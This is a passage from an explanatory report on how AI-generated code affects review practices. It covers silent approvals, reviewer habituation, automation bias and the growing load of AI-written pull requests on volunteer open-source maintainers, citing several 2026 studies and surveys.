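The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled. Someone with eight hours a week could comment on far more than three, so the limit can't have been a set allotment of review hours like Ines's. Reviewers were also writing and supervising code under a target that counted merged PRs. They seem to have put about the same effort into written feedback as before and handled the extra reviews with silent approvals. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the count doesn't show how many were rubber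 stamps.

### Merge and revert rates stayed steady

He and colleagues found no sudden decline once a third of PRs went without human review. The share of PRs that merged stayed about flat, as did the revert rate, which tracks changes that undo earlier ones. One might have expected trouble if human reviews had been catching many serious faults. The automated reviewers may have caught some of the faults that people would have found, and some of the skipped reviews may have been of little use.

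The researchers also tested whether AI-labelled PRs led to more repair work. In the week after such a PR merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other PRs. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a PR with a new feature, which faulty code wouldn't explain. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. People who used AI were busier in general, not with repairs in particular.

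This is useful evidence against a collapse in quality, but the measures are narrow. The merge rate can hold steady while the code gets worse if reviewers raise fewer objections. The revert rate misses faults that developers fix with a new change, as well as faults that nobody has noticed. A security hole may do no visible harm for years, and developers rarely revert code because it is hard to maintain.

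McIntosh and colleagues counted bugs for six months after each release, but at this company human review was thinnest in early 2026 and the data end that April, so bugs in the least-reviewed changes had the least time to appear. The researchers also didn't compare changes that a person had reviewed with similar changes that nobody had, which would have been the best way to show the value of the missing reviews.

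One result that seemed to favour AI-written code is now weaker. The first version of the paper reported that AI-labelled PRs were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverted. The revised version reports the same number as the difference in how likely a PR *is* to be a revert. This doesn't measure how often AI-written code had to be undone, because the PR that removes a faulty change may have a different label from the one that introduced it.

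Bug-fix PRs per developer rose by an estimated 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all PRs. Developers may have used the extra speed to clear old bugs, or there may have been more new bugs to fix. The study can't distinguish between these explanations without the company's records of bugs and outages.

### Much more code, somewhat more software

At most projects, more work remains after a PR is merged before anyone uses the software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see how much of the gain from AI carries through to software people use. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. It then compared each person's output 21 to 30 weeks later with their previous average.

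They made separate estimates for autocomplete, for agents that work alongside a developer, and for agents that work alone, and added the three together. The table gives output as a multiple of its level before any of these tools.

| Output | Multiple |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

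Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the numbered versions of the software that a project packages for its users, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages where people still do most of the work, including review. In their model, code that an agent produces without supervision adds nothing until a person has checked it, unless it needs no checking.

They also estimated how well more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If output at one stage grows by a factor of *G* and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, the growth there is:

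next stage = (0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the output of one stage then raises the output of the next by 43% and of the one after that by 25%. Even unlimited output at one stage would raise the next stage's output by no more than 59%. Code owners receive more changes, but how many get through depends on the hours people have for them.

Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. They fitted it only to autocomplete. It underestimated how much agents would raise the number of PRs, because agents can also do some of the later-stage work. The model also can't separate review from testing, design or deciding what to ship. The data come from public repositories, many of which have only one developer.

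Releases are also an imprecise measure of output, because a project can put ten changes or a hundred into a single release. Slow growth in releases therefore doesn't prove that finished work is stuck waiting for a reviewer. The estimate covers only developers who had made a release before adopting AI. Among them, releases rose by 29% for Claude Code users but hardly at all for OpenAI Codex users. New apps on Apple's App Store grew faster, from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of those new apps in their first three months didn't rise, so it isn't clear that more software was reaching people who wanted it.

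At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged PRs per engineer more than doubled, and the company deployed them automatically. It avoided the review bottleneck by no longer having a human review nearly a third of its PRs. A project that requires an owner's approval for every change can't do this. Unless it finds more owners, its additional changes will either wait or get shorter reviews.

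## When does approval become a rubber stamp?

Suppose Priya approves two changes to the billing code without comment. She spent half an hour on the first, followed a refund through every step and found nothing wrong. She read only the title of the second. Her second approval is a rubber stamp, an approval given without examining the change. GitHub records both approvals the same way, so only Priya knows which one was a rubber stamp.

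Many approvals fall between these two. A reviewer may study one file and skim four others, or check the logic but not the tests. Researchers usually can't watch people read, so they rely on indirect signs: how long a review took, how much the reviewer wrote and which faults the reviewer missed.

### Time, comments and missed faults

A very short review is the clearest sign of a rubber stamp. Nobody can read 2,000 changed lines in a minute, so an approval that quick is almost certainly one unless the reviewer had already seen the code. GitHub shows when a PR was opened and when it was approved, but a long gap between the two is much weaker evidence of careful review, because the PR may have spent most of that time waiting.

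The time someone spends looking at code can be a misleading measure of how closely they review it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which participants saw the labels. Participants looked longer at labelled code, by as much as 60% for one 25-line passage. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length as on unlabelled code, and closer line-by-line reading would normally shorten those jumps. Yet many participants believed they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure who found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

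A comment on a specific line suggests that somebody looked at that line, but it doesn't show that they checked whether the code works. Khojah and colleagues cite research by Beller and others in which only about 15% of the changes resulting from code review fixed functional problems, while the rest concerned things like structure and documentation. A reviewer can leave ten remarks about naming and miss a wrong refund amount. A lack of comments doesn't prove that the review was careless either, since a careful reviewer may have found nothing wrong.

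Missed faults are the most direct sign that approval has become a rubber stamp, but a team learns of one only when it causes trouble, which may take months. Careful reviewers also miss many faults, so a missed fault doesn't prove that the reviewer wasn't paying attention.

### Do reviewers relax as they get used to agents?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of declining attention among 400 people in the AIDev data from early 2025 who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written PRs. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, with the rest being requests for changes or comments without a decision. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 0.79 in the last.

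Yu and colleagues conclude that the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people stop looking closely after enough good experiences. Approval rates for human PRs in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. The agents' PRs weren't getting smaller either. The researchers also argue that if reviewers had learned that the agents deserved more trust, they would have approved more PRs but kept inspecting and commenting as before.

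That argument is weak, because reviewers comment mainly when they find a problem. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read just as closely as before would approve more and comment less. All four agents that the researchers analyzed separately received updates during the period, and the study has no measure of code quality. The median time from opening to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes time in the queue.

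*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that the wording of reviewers' comments also drifts with experience, more than chance would explain, and proposes this as an early warning of habituation. But changes in the work could cause the same drift.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written PRs with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the rate for human-written PRs, about 14%, by early 2026. The paper presents this trend as running opposite to the habituation result. Both findings can be right, since this one concerns whether anyone reviewed a PR and the habituation result concerns what reviewers did. The habituation data also end at about the time this decline began.

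Agents' work gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written PRs, while 21.5% of human-written PRs were examined only by their authors.

### What reviewers say about their own reviews

Only reviewers know how closely they read, so one way to find out is to ask them. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company. They also surveyed others there in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. The table lists some of the problems respondents reported. The last two columns cover only respondents who had also reviewed code before AI-assisted authoring, and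 the rest of that group saw no change.

| What the reviewer experienced | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A change that was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| A review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| An author who couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

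Of the respondents, 56% agreed that code review now left them more mentally drained, while 24% disagreed. Slightly fewer (53%) said they had less patience and focus for it than before, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee complained that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

The third row comes closest to an admission of shallow review. But a review can fall short of what someone wanted and still be a real examination, so the row doesn't show that a third of reviewers rubber-stamp half their changes. The last row matters because a reviewer who can't follow a change would normally ask its author. If the author doesn't know why the agent wrote it that way, the reviewer has to work it out alone or take it on trust.

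Newman and colleagues emailed 28,130 people, but only 9% gave a usable response and 6% finished the survey. Frustrated reviewers may have been keener to answer, or the most overloaded may have had no time, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Respondents also had to remember what review was like before AI. The interviewees gave a gloomier picture, but the researchers had chosen most of them for their heavy review loads, and the survey contradicted some of their complaints. For example, 31% of respondents said that code authors now ignored review comments less often, while 24% said more often.

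Other results suggest that review is changing as well as deteriorating. Among respondents, 71% said it had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. A reviewer who leaves fewer comments on small errors may be spending the time on whether the change should be made. Some of this work used to happen before review, as 44% said that code authors discussed design with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed.

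Of the respondents who used AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. But using it wasn't associated with less difficulty keeping up, and 46% said that after relying on it, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

AI also makes written comments a less reliable sign of human attention. Among 996 respondents who described how they used AI for review, 23% had it generate comments and post them automatically, and 13% posted its comments by hand without changing them. At the company He and colleagues studied, where the share of substantive reviews was already shrinking, some of those reviews may have consisted of AI-generated comments posted from a person's account.

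### Careful reviewers miss faults too

Experiments can measure what reviewers miss because researchers know where the bugs are. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues gave 106 participants, mostly software developers, a change spread over five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each (*First Come First Served*, 2022). They hid one bug in the first file and another in the last, without telling participants to expect either.

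One bug was a discount rule that should have applied to customers from membership level 2 upward but skipped level 2. The other was a missing instruction that doubled the shipping cost for orders to the UK. Of the 106 participants, 52 found the discount bug and 50 found the shipping bug. Only 26 found both, and 30 found neither.

These reviews were not rubber stamps, because the researchers had excluded the participants most likely to have rubber-stamped the code, those who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes. Among the remaining participants, time spent on the review didn't predict whether they found either bug.

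The order of the files affected whether people found the discount bug. When it was in the first file, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), and when it was in the last, 18 of 50 did (36%). The position of the shipping bug made no statistically significant difference. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so in the earlier refund example Ines's file, `reports/monthly.py`, would come last. More than 70% of participants said afterwards that they didn't think a bug's position had affected whether they found it.

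A longer review doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI researchers paid contractors to review AI-written Python code into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes per example, but they caught substantially fewer of the bugs than two AI systems did. The bugs were unusually hard, since the people inserting them had been asked to check that an AI critic sometimes missed them. But the researchers also found that reviewers sometimes lacked knowledge of the libraries involved.

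None of these reviewers owned the code or had worked on it before. An owner might do better, especially when finding a fault requires knowledge of the wider system. But Fregnan and colleagues used a small, self-contained change, and real PRs may be much harder to follow.

A developer may not be a reliable check on her own agent's work. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which people programmed with AI assistants. Only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the code took a user's identity from the submitted data instead of the secure login session, which would let anyone edit somebody else's profile. The other asked the AI whether it had further security concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. The sample was small, and the participants were writing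 software with an assistant, not conducting formal reviews.

### When an AI has already reviewed the change

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust an automated system too much and check less for themselves. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where someone accepts a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the system didn't point out.

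*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how starting from an AI review affects a human's code review. The researchers planted 48 problems, from poor documentation to serious bugs, in 12 small programs and analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and a third started from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers wrote themselves but presented as an AI's work.

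| Starting point | Median share of planted problems in the final review | Average number of problems reported | Different lines commented on, all reviews together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI review | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete list presented as AI | 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

Developers who had ChatGPT's review reported more problems than those working alone, but no more of the planted ones. ChatGPT had listed 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers barely added any. They would have reached about 71% if they had kept its findings and searched for the rest as successfully as people working alone. That estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, and the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people to spot. But the comments also suggest that developers searched less for what ChatGPT had missed, because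 those who started from an AI review tended to stay with the lines it had mentioned.

This is consistent with an error of omission. The AI review seems to have narrowed the reviewers' search, yet the final review looked longer and more complete than one written without help. One bug that ChatGPT missed converted numbers to base 8 when the program was supposed to use base 16. Tufano and colleagues found no saving in review time and no increase in confidence, even when reviewers had the complete list.

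Current AI reviewers are far more capable than GPT-4, so the 50% in the second row is out of date as an estimate of what such a combination can find. The last row, where the final reviews usually included every planted problem, is a better guide to a very strong AI reviewer. McAleese and colleagues also found that contractors with an AI critic wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone. These teams caught about as many bugs as the AI alone, with fewer false alarms.

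A strong AI reviewer can therefore improve the code while the person contributes less to finding its faults. The better code may be worth it, but the person's approval is then weak evidence of what a second, independent examination would have found. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI review agents, warns against over-trusting AI reviews and cites a controlled study with the same findings.

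### Duplicated code and friendly comments

Some faults are invisible to a reviewer who reads every changed line, because they depend on code elsewhere in the repository. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, studied one of these, new functions that repeat what an existing function already does. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that do similar things. For each PR, they compared every new function with every existing one and took the highest similarity as the PR's redundancy score:

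redundancy = the highest value of cos(*v*(new function), *v*(existing function))

Here *v* is a function's list of numbers, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The analysis excluded functions that a PR had only moved or renamed. Across 617 PRs in one repository, crewAI, the average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people.

Huang and colleagues also ran emotion-detection software on human review comments from a larger set of 3,858 Python PRs. Comments on agents' PRs were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry or disgusted. The researchers suggest that agents' code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant, so duplication builds up unnoticed.

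The redundancy result is suggestive, but it comes from a single project. The score takes the highest match, so a PR that adds ten functions has more chances of a high score than one that adds two. The researchers didn't adjust for this, so agents may have scored higher partly because they added more functions.

The evidence about reviewers is weaker. The researchers measured emotion across many projects but redundancy in only one, so they didn't test whether people were friendlier about the duplicated code. A reviewer can also politely ask for a duplicate to be removed, or approve it without leaving a comment to analyze. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites the study as showing that reviewers "feel better" about approving agents' code, but the study didn't measure that.

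Reviewers do catch some of this duplication. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of respondents said they saw code reimplementing existing functionality at least half the time. Spotting it takes knowledge of the rest of the codebase, so a newcomer may miss it even after reading the change carefully. This is a good reason to involve an owner.

### What an owner's approval certifies

When GitHub requires an owner's approval, a PR can be merged under that rule only after an account listed as an owner approves it. The owner has a chance to review the change and can refuse it, and maintainers know whom to ask if something goes wrong. But the approval doesn't show that the owner opened the file, understood the change or considered its effects elsewhere, nor does it show that the code is correct.

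An approval's value as evidence depends on how carefully the reviewer read the change. Suppose that ten of every 100 changes contain a serious fault and that Priya, reading carefully, catches half of them, which is about the rate at which reviewers caught each bug in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues. She approves the other 95 changes, of which five, or 5.3%, are still faulty. If she approves everything unread, 10% of the approved changes are faulty. If she reads carefully half the time, the figure is 7.7%.

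It is hard to tell from outside whether Priya is reviewing carefully. In 20 approvals, she would let through about one faulty change if she were careful and about two if she were careless, and chance could easily reverse that difference. Requiring her approval ensures that she approves every merged change to her files, but not that she reviews each one carefully when she is busy.

Even a conscientious reviewer may read only part of the change she approves. GitHub's guide describes a ten-minute review for agent-written PRs in which the reviewer checks for weakened tests, searches for duplicated functions and traces the most important path through the code from start to finish. An owner who did all of this would have made a reasonable review, but she might still have approved several other paths without reading them.

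## What has the volume done to volunteer maintainers?

Priya and Ines review changes as part of a paid job, and the changes come from colleagues. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and anyone with a GitHub account can usually send them a PR. A company can hire reviewers or tell its developers to slow down, but a stranger can send an open-source project 50 PRs without adding anyone to review them.

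Few projects could pay for one. In 2024 the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's $292 million. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) takes these figures from six authors who wrote for the Association for Computing Machinery's policy council. They accept that AI-written code may improve, but a person still has to judge the added volume.

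### Less effort to submit than to review

The work of preparing a PR used to limit how many arrived. Wiles, who is himself enthusiastic about AI tools, calls this effort a natural gate in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (2026). Suppose an outsider once needed eight hours to understand and fix a bug, and a maintainer needed one hour to review the fix. If an agent can produce a similar fix from a five-minute prompt, the outsider can submit 96 PRs in the same eight hours, and maintainers would need 96 hours to review them.

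Some people have a reason to send so many pull requests, because recruiters look at GitHub profiles, which display a developer's contributions. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes how someone can ask an AI system to list interesting projects, find problems in them and open pull requests, without using or caring about any of the software. Neil suspects that this explains much of the change he has seen as a maintainer over the past year, but he can't know his contributors' motives.

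### Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion is a query engine, software that other programs use to search and combine data. Andrew Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open PRs in the summer and 500 by mid-October. From June to October, the number of accounts opening their first DataFusion PR each month more than tripled.

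In September one account opened 12 PRs in under three hours. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have taken a maintainer six hours. Several accounts sent PRs to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500 PRs.

Lamb used to believe that anyone who had learned the project, its programming language and its procedures well enough to open a PR deserved a review. That effort showed the contributor's commitment to the project, and Lamb showed his commitment to the contributor by reviewing the PR. When there were more PRs than the maintainers could review, he had to give up that rule, which he found deeply demotivating.

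In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) explains why the reviews themselves had become less rewarding. His comments often drew what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes. He learned little from these exchanges and doubted that the contributors learned anything. He could have prompted an agent himself, so going through a contributor only added work. Meanwhile, established contributors often waited weeks for him, and larger projects progressed more slowly than he wanted. He admits that his habit of starting too many things at once was partly to blame.

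In October Lamb decided to prioritize four groups of PRs: those from people who use the software, those from earlier contributors, those other contributors had already approved, and those from GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. The project also changed its rules, and he began requesting changes more often.

| Change | How it works | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
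| Limit on open PRs | Contributors without write access can have three open at a time, excluding drafts | No figures |
| Human oversight of agents | The AI policy asks agents not to open PRs without meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close those that lack it sooner | No figures |
| Faster closing | A script identifies very prolific authors, and maintainers close their PRs if they ignore comments or paste in agent output | No figures |
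| Tests in contributors' copies | Tests run in the contributor's own copy of the repository and use that person's GitHub allowance | Waits for tests fell from over seven hours on some days to minutes |
| More requests for changes | Lamb checks approved PRs before they merge | One PR shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164, another from over 1,200 changed lines to 191 |

The limit was in force by 19 October, but the number of open PRs was still climbing on 1 December. A cap of three per account stops one person from opening 12 at once, but it doesn't limit how many new accounts can open PRs. The backlog might have been larger without the rules, though the posts give no figures that would show whether it was.

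Moving the tests worked quickly because the project was short of computing time and could shift that load to the people sending the PRs, which it can't do with the demand on maintainers' attention. Lamb chose the two PRs that shrank as examples to show that insisting on clarity is worthwhile, and each took several rounds of review.

Lamb also sees more maintainers approving PRs apparently just because a coding agent approved them, and he thinks this has lowered code quality.

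This is one maintainer's account. He infers from the pattern of submissions that agents wrote most of the new PRs, and he doesn't say how many hours the maintainers spent. He notes that the faults he sees in AI-generated PRs, such as fixing a symptom or solving a problem nobody has, are common in human-written ones too.

### Burnout in large projects

Like DataFusion, Vercel's AI SDK toolkit has a backlog, with almost 800 open PRs by late June, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026). The broadest evidence comes from a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, published in October. *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of maintainers said contributions had grown since the rise of generative AI, and 69% said so in projects with more than 50 contributors.

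Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming PRs were "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated work), rising to 31% for large projects. Carter, who directs the foundation's research, reports in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of maintainers of large projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer.

Large projects may not cope any better than small ones. A project with 60 contributors may have only a handful of people who can merge changes, and its popularity attracts more submissions from strangers.

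In *Red Hat Funded a Report*, Rudra (2026) reports that burnout was the most common concern among maintainers of large projects, at 63%, while 60% named the quality of contributions. The three-point gap is too small to mean much, since it would be only seven people even if all 234 respondents had maintained large projects. The more useful result is that well over half of these maintainers were worried about burnout.

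The foundation recruited respondents through its newsletters and social media and through partners' channels, including those of Red Hat, the survey's sponsor. The respondents don't represent open source as a whole, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Rudra points out that the 25% is an estimate from 111 respondents, not a count. Maintainers may also remember infuriating PRs better than ordinary ones, which could skew the estimate.

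Contributors described their own habits in more reassuring terms. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it. This can be true even if a quarter of PRs are slop, because one account can submit 500 careless PRs, as many as 500 careful people submitting one each.

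### PRs that maintainers marked as slop

Maintainers sometimes add "slop" to a PR's title or labels when they reject it. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for this and similar terms. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 PRs from July 2024 to July 2026, submitted by 1,074 accounts to 76 repositories. Very few were from before September 2025, but 62 were from January 2026 and more than 325 were from each of the last three months of that period.

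Only 11 of these PRs merged, and 97.9% closed without merging, half of them within about six and a half hours. A low merge rate is almost guaranteed here, because maintainers mostly use the word for PRs they are rejecting. That rate doesn't apply to agent-written PRs in general, most of which merged in the AIDev data.

The flagged PRs were usually small, with a median of one commit, two changed files and 37 lines added or removed in total. Two thirds linked to an existing issue, so many submitters had at least found a listed problem to work on. Only 14% disclosed AI use at the outset.

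Raskin and colleagues also read what maintainers and bots wrote when they flagged or closed each PR. The next table regroups their 24 categories of reasons. A single PR can have several reasons.

| Reason for flagging or closing | Times recorded |
| --- | --- |
| The change itself, for example because it was pointless, wrong, untested or a duplicate | 699 |
| No reason given | 439 |
| AI use, including breaches of AI policy and "looks AI to me" | 328 |
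| Breach of other contribution guidelines | 167 |
| The submitter, for example a suspicious profile, no reply or self-promotion | 127 |

Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the 1,779 PRs the researchers could still read, or about a quarter, although the paper's abstract says that most of the PRs had no stated reason. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and Click, account for 339 of those 439. In the other 74 repositories, maintainers gave no reason for about one PR in ten. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue, though a project may also have a policy of not arguing with people who send slop.

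Transformers and Click accounted for 42% of the flagged PRs, so the overall figures partly reflect those two projects' practices. The search also misses projects that reject such PRs without using any of the search terms. DataFusion's label "Prolific Author", for example, contains none of them. The 76 repositories are therefore a minimum, and some of the increase may reflect wider use of the word "slop". Maintainers may also have flagged some beginners' own work by mistake. Only 4.1% of authors protested, but a wrongly accused newcomer may leave without protesting.

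### Merge rates in 294 popular projects

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines PRs whether or not anyone complained about them. It covers more than 1.2 million PRs in 294 repositories from 2023 to 2025, after removing accounts marked as bots. The repositories are active projects with at least 5,000 stars, taken from a directory of projects that offer easy tasks to newcomers.

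They needed to estimate what would have happened in 2025 without the spread of AI tools, which is the counterfactual. Their model learned the usual weekly level and variation of each measure from 2023 and 2024 and projected them into 2025. The effect is then:

relative effect = (observed − expected) ÷ expected

| Contributors | Extra PRs a week | Change in number of PRs | Change in merge rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
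| All | 520 | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Recurring | 497 | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time | 25 | +5.8% | −18.2% |

One-time contributors are people who sent a repository exactly one PR or issue. The 18.2% drop in their merge rate is relative to the expected rate, and amounts to about nine percentage points. This implies that about half of their PRs would have merged without the change, and about two in five did.

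This looks like good evidence that one-time contributors were sending worse code, but they sent only about one PR in 20, and recurring contributors supplied nearly all of the growth. The reported figures imply that one-time contributors' unmerged PRs rose by roughly 50 a week across the 294 projects, or about one more per project every six weeks. That increase is too small to explain a flood, although a few projects may have received far more than the average.

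One repository may also account for much of the growth. Kibana, which the company Elastic develops, averaged 364 PRs a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. If it would otherwise have stayed at its 2024 level, it supplied about a third of the extra 520. Many of those PRs probably came from paid staff.

The merge rates aren't quite consistent either. If recurring contributors sent about 95% of the PRs and their merge rate fell by 3.5%, the overall rate should have fallen by at least about as much, not by 1.1%. The mismatch may arise because Afroz and colleagues estimated each counterfactual separately, but it suggests that the estimates are less exact than they look.

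The study has no data on who used AI. It treats all of 2025 as the AI period, so the estimated effect includes anything else that changed that year. Merge rates could have fallen because the code got worse, or because busy maintainers became stricter or left more PRs open. A test with January 2024 as a false starting date found no effect on PRs, which makes an older trend less likely but doesn't separate the possible causes within 2025. The data also end before the sharp rise in agent-written PRs during 2026.

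### A maintainer who welcomes the change

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. He estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that about 80% of the PRs he receives involve AI. The early AI-generated fixes he found in other people's copies of the project were usually wrong or treated only the symptom. He writes that AI-generated fixes have improved over the past year and are now "landing in the right ballpark".

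One maintainer used to get bug reports that he might fix if he had a free evening. Now users often send a detailed PR, and he is grateful for it even when the code needs more work, because it shows that someone ran into a real problem. Before reading a patch line by line, he has Claude and ChatGPT review it. He pays for both tools himself, and they routinely find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. If a contributor disappears before completing an important fix, the maintainer can finish it.

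This is one person's estimate of one project, and he doesn't say how many PRs he receives. A maintainer who gets a few good PRs a week has time to repair the weak ones, but one with hundreds open doesn't. The SwiftTerm PRs he describes also come from people who use the library, the group that Lamb now puts first. De Icaza acknowledges that his way of reviewing would be hard to scale up where a few maintainers are already overstretched.

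### AI authorship, volume or accountability?

AI authorship doesn't seem to be the main burden, since many maintainers don't mind the code their own agents write. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) describes how agents took over the chores on his 15-year-old WordPress plugin, while he reads every change and makes the decisions himself. MacManus reports that the projects Flue and tldraw refuse outside PRs, partly because AI usually generates them, but use their own agents to write changes. Like Balter, the maintainers of these projects know what they asked their agents to do and why.

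A large volume of reports can burden maintainers even when the reports are good. In January 2026, the data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, after AI-generated reports overwhelmed it. By April, according to Zorz, curl's lead developer said the slop had stopped and the project was getting a growing number of very good reports, nearly all written with AI's help. Better tools may have caused this, or ending the payments may have driven away careless reporters. A good report can still take more of a maintainer's time than a bad one, because someone has to fix the flaw.

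PRs take longer to review when submitters can't explain their code. Suppose a maintainer spends an hour rejecting 20 obviously bad PRs, at three minutes each. Two plausible PRs could take two hours if each goes through three 20-minute rounds with a submitter who pastes the maintainer's questions into a chatbot, and the maintainer may still not know whether anyone understands the code.

De Icaza is otherwise pleased with AI contributions, but he describes the same behaviour and writes that even occasional encounters with it can enrage a maintainer. Security reports have the problem too. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says many people who submit reports can't answer maintainers' follow-up questions.

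The flagged PRs can't show how often authors fail to answer maintainers' questions. Raskin and colleagues recorded "unresponsive author" as a maintainer's reason for not merging a PR only 20 times, but half of the unmerged PRs were closed within hours, probably before many of their authors had been asked anything.

No study here measured maintainers' hours, so it remains uncertain how much of their burden comes from the volume of PRs and how much from contributors' lack of accountability. The two are linked, because someone who has to understand each change before submitting it can't open 12 PRs in three hours. AI authorship matters mainly because it lets people skip that step. But accountability wouldn't remove the whole burden. In Afroz and colleagues' data, most of the growth in PRs came from recurring contributors, who may understand their code and still send more than maintainers have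 time to read.

### Fewer chances for newcomers

The easiest way for maintainers to protect their time is to pay less attention to people they don't know, but this threatens the future supply of maintainers, who usually start as newcomers. Lamb used to review new contributors' PRs first, partly as an investment in the community, but now reviews them after PRs from contributors with a track record.

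Carter reports that 71% of maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey said AI has made it easier for newcomers to begin. But Zorz reports that more respondents thought newcomers now needed extra mentoring than thought they needed less, and the same busy maintainers have to provide it.

Mentoring has also become harder, according to messages that Afroz and colleagues collected from a mailing list for open-source mentors. One mentor wrote that a newcomer's patch used to show where the person was confused, but AI now hides that confusion. Another wrote that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout. These remarks come from people who chose to post about the problem, so they can't show how many mentors feel the same way.

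Maintainers who neglect newcomers may not notice the loss for years, since contributors take time to learn enough to review other people's work. Lamb accepts that his priorities make it hard for newcomers to build the track record they need, but he expects motivated people to find a way.

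## Does the owner still know the code when agents write and repair it?

Newcomers learn a codebase by changing it and fixing what they break, and owners keep their knowledge up to date in much the same way. If agents take over both the changes and the fixes, owners may gradually lose that knowledge, and ownership figures may not show the loss.

### One component, two ownership figures

In the earlier component, the owner made 62 of the 100 commits, a second developer made 30 and eight others made one each. If a coding agent then makes another 100, the owner's share depends on who gets credit for them.

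| Measure | Before the agent | Agent counts as a contributor | Owner launched the agent and gets the credit | One of the eight launched it and gets the credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's share | 62% | 31% | 81% | 31% |
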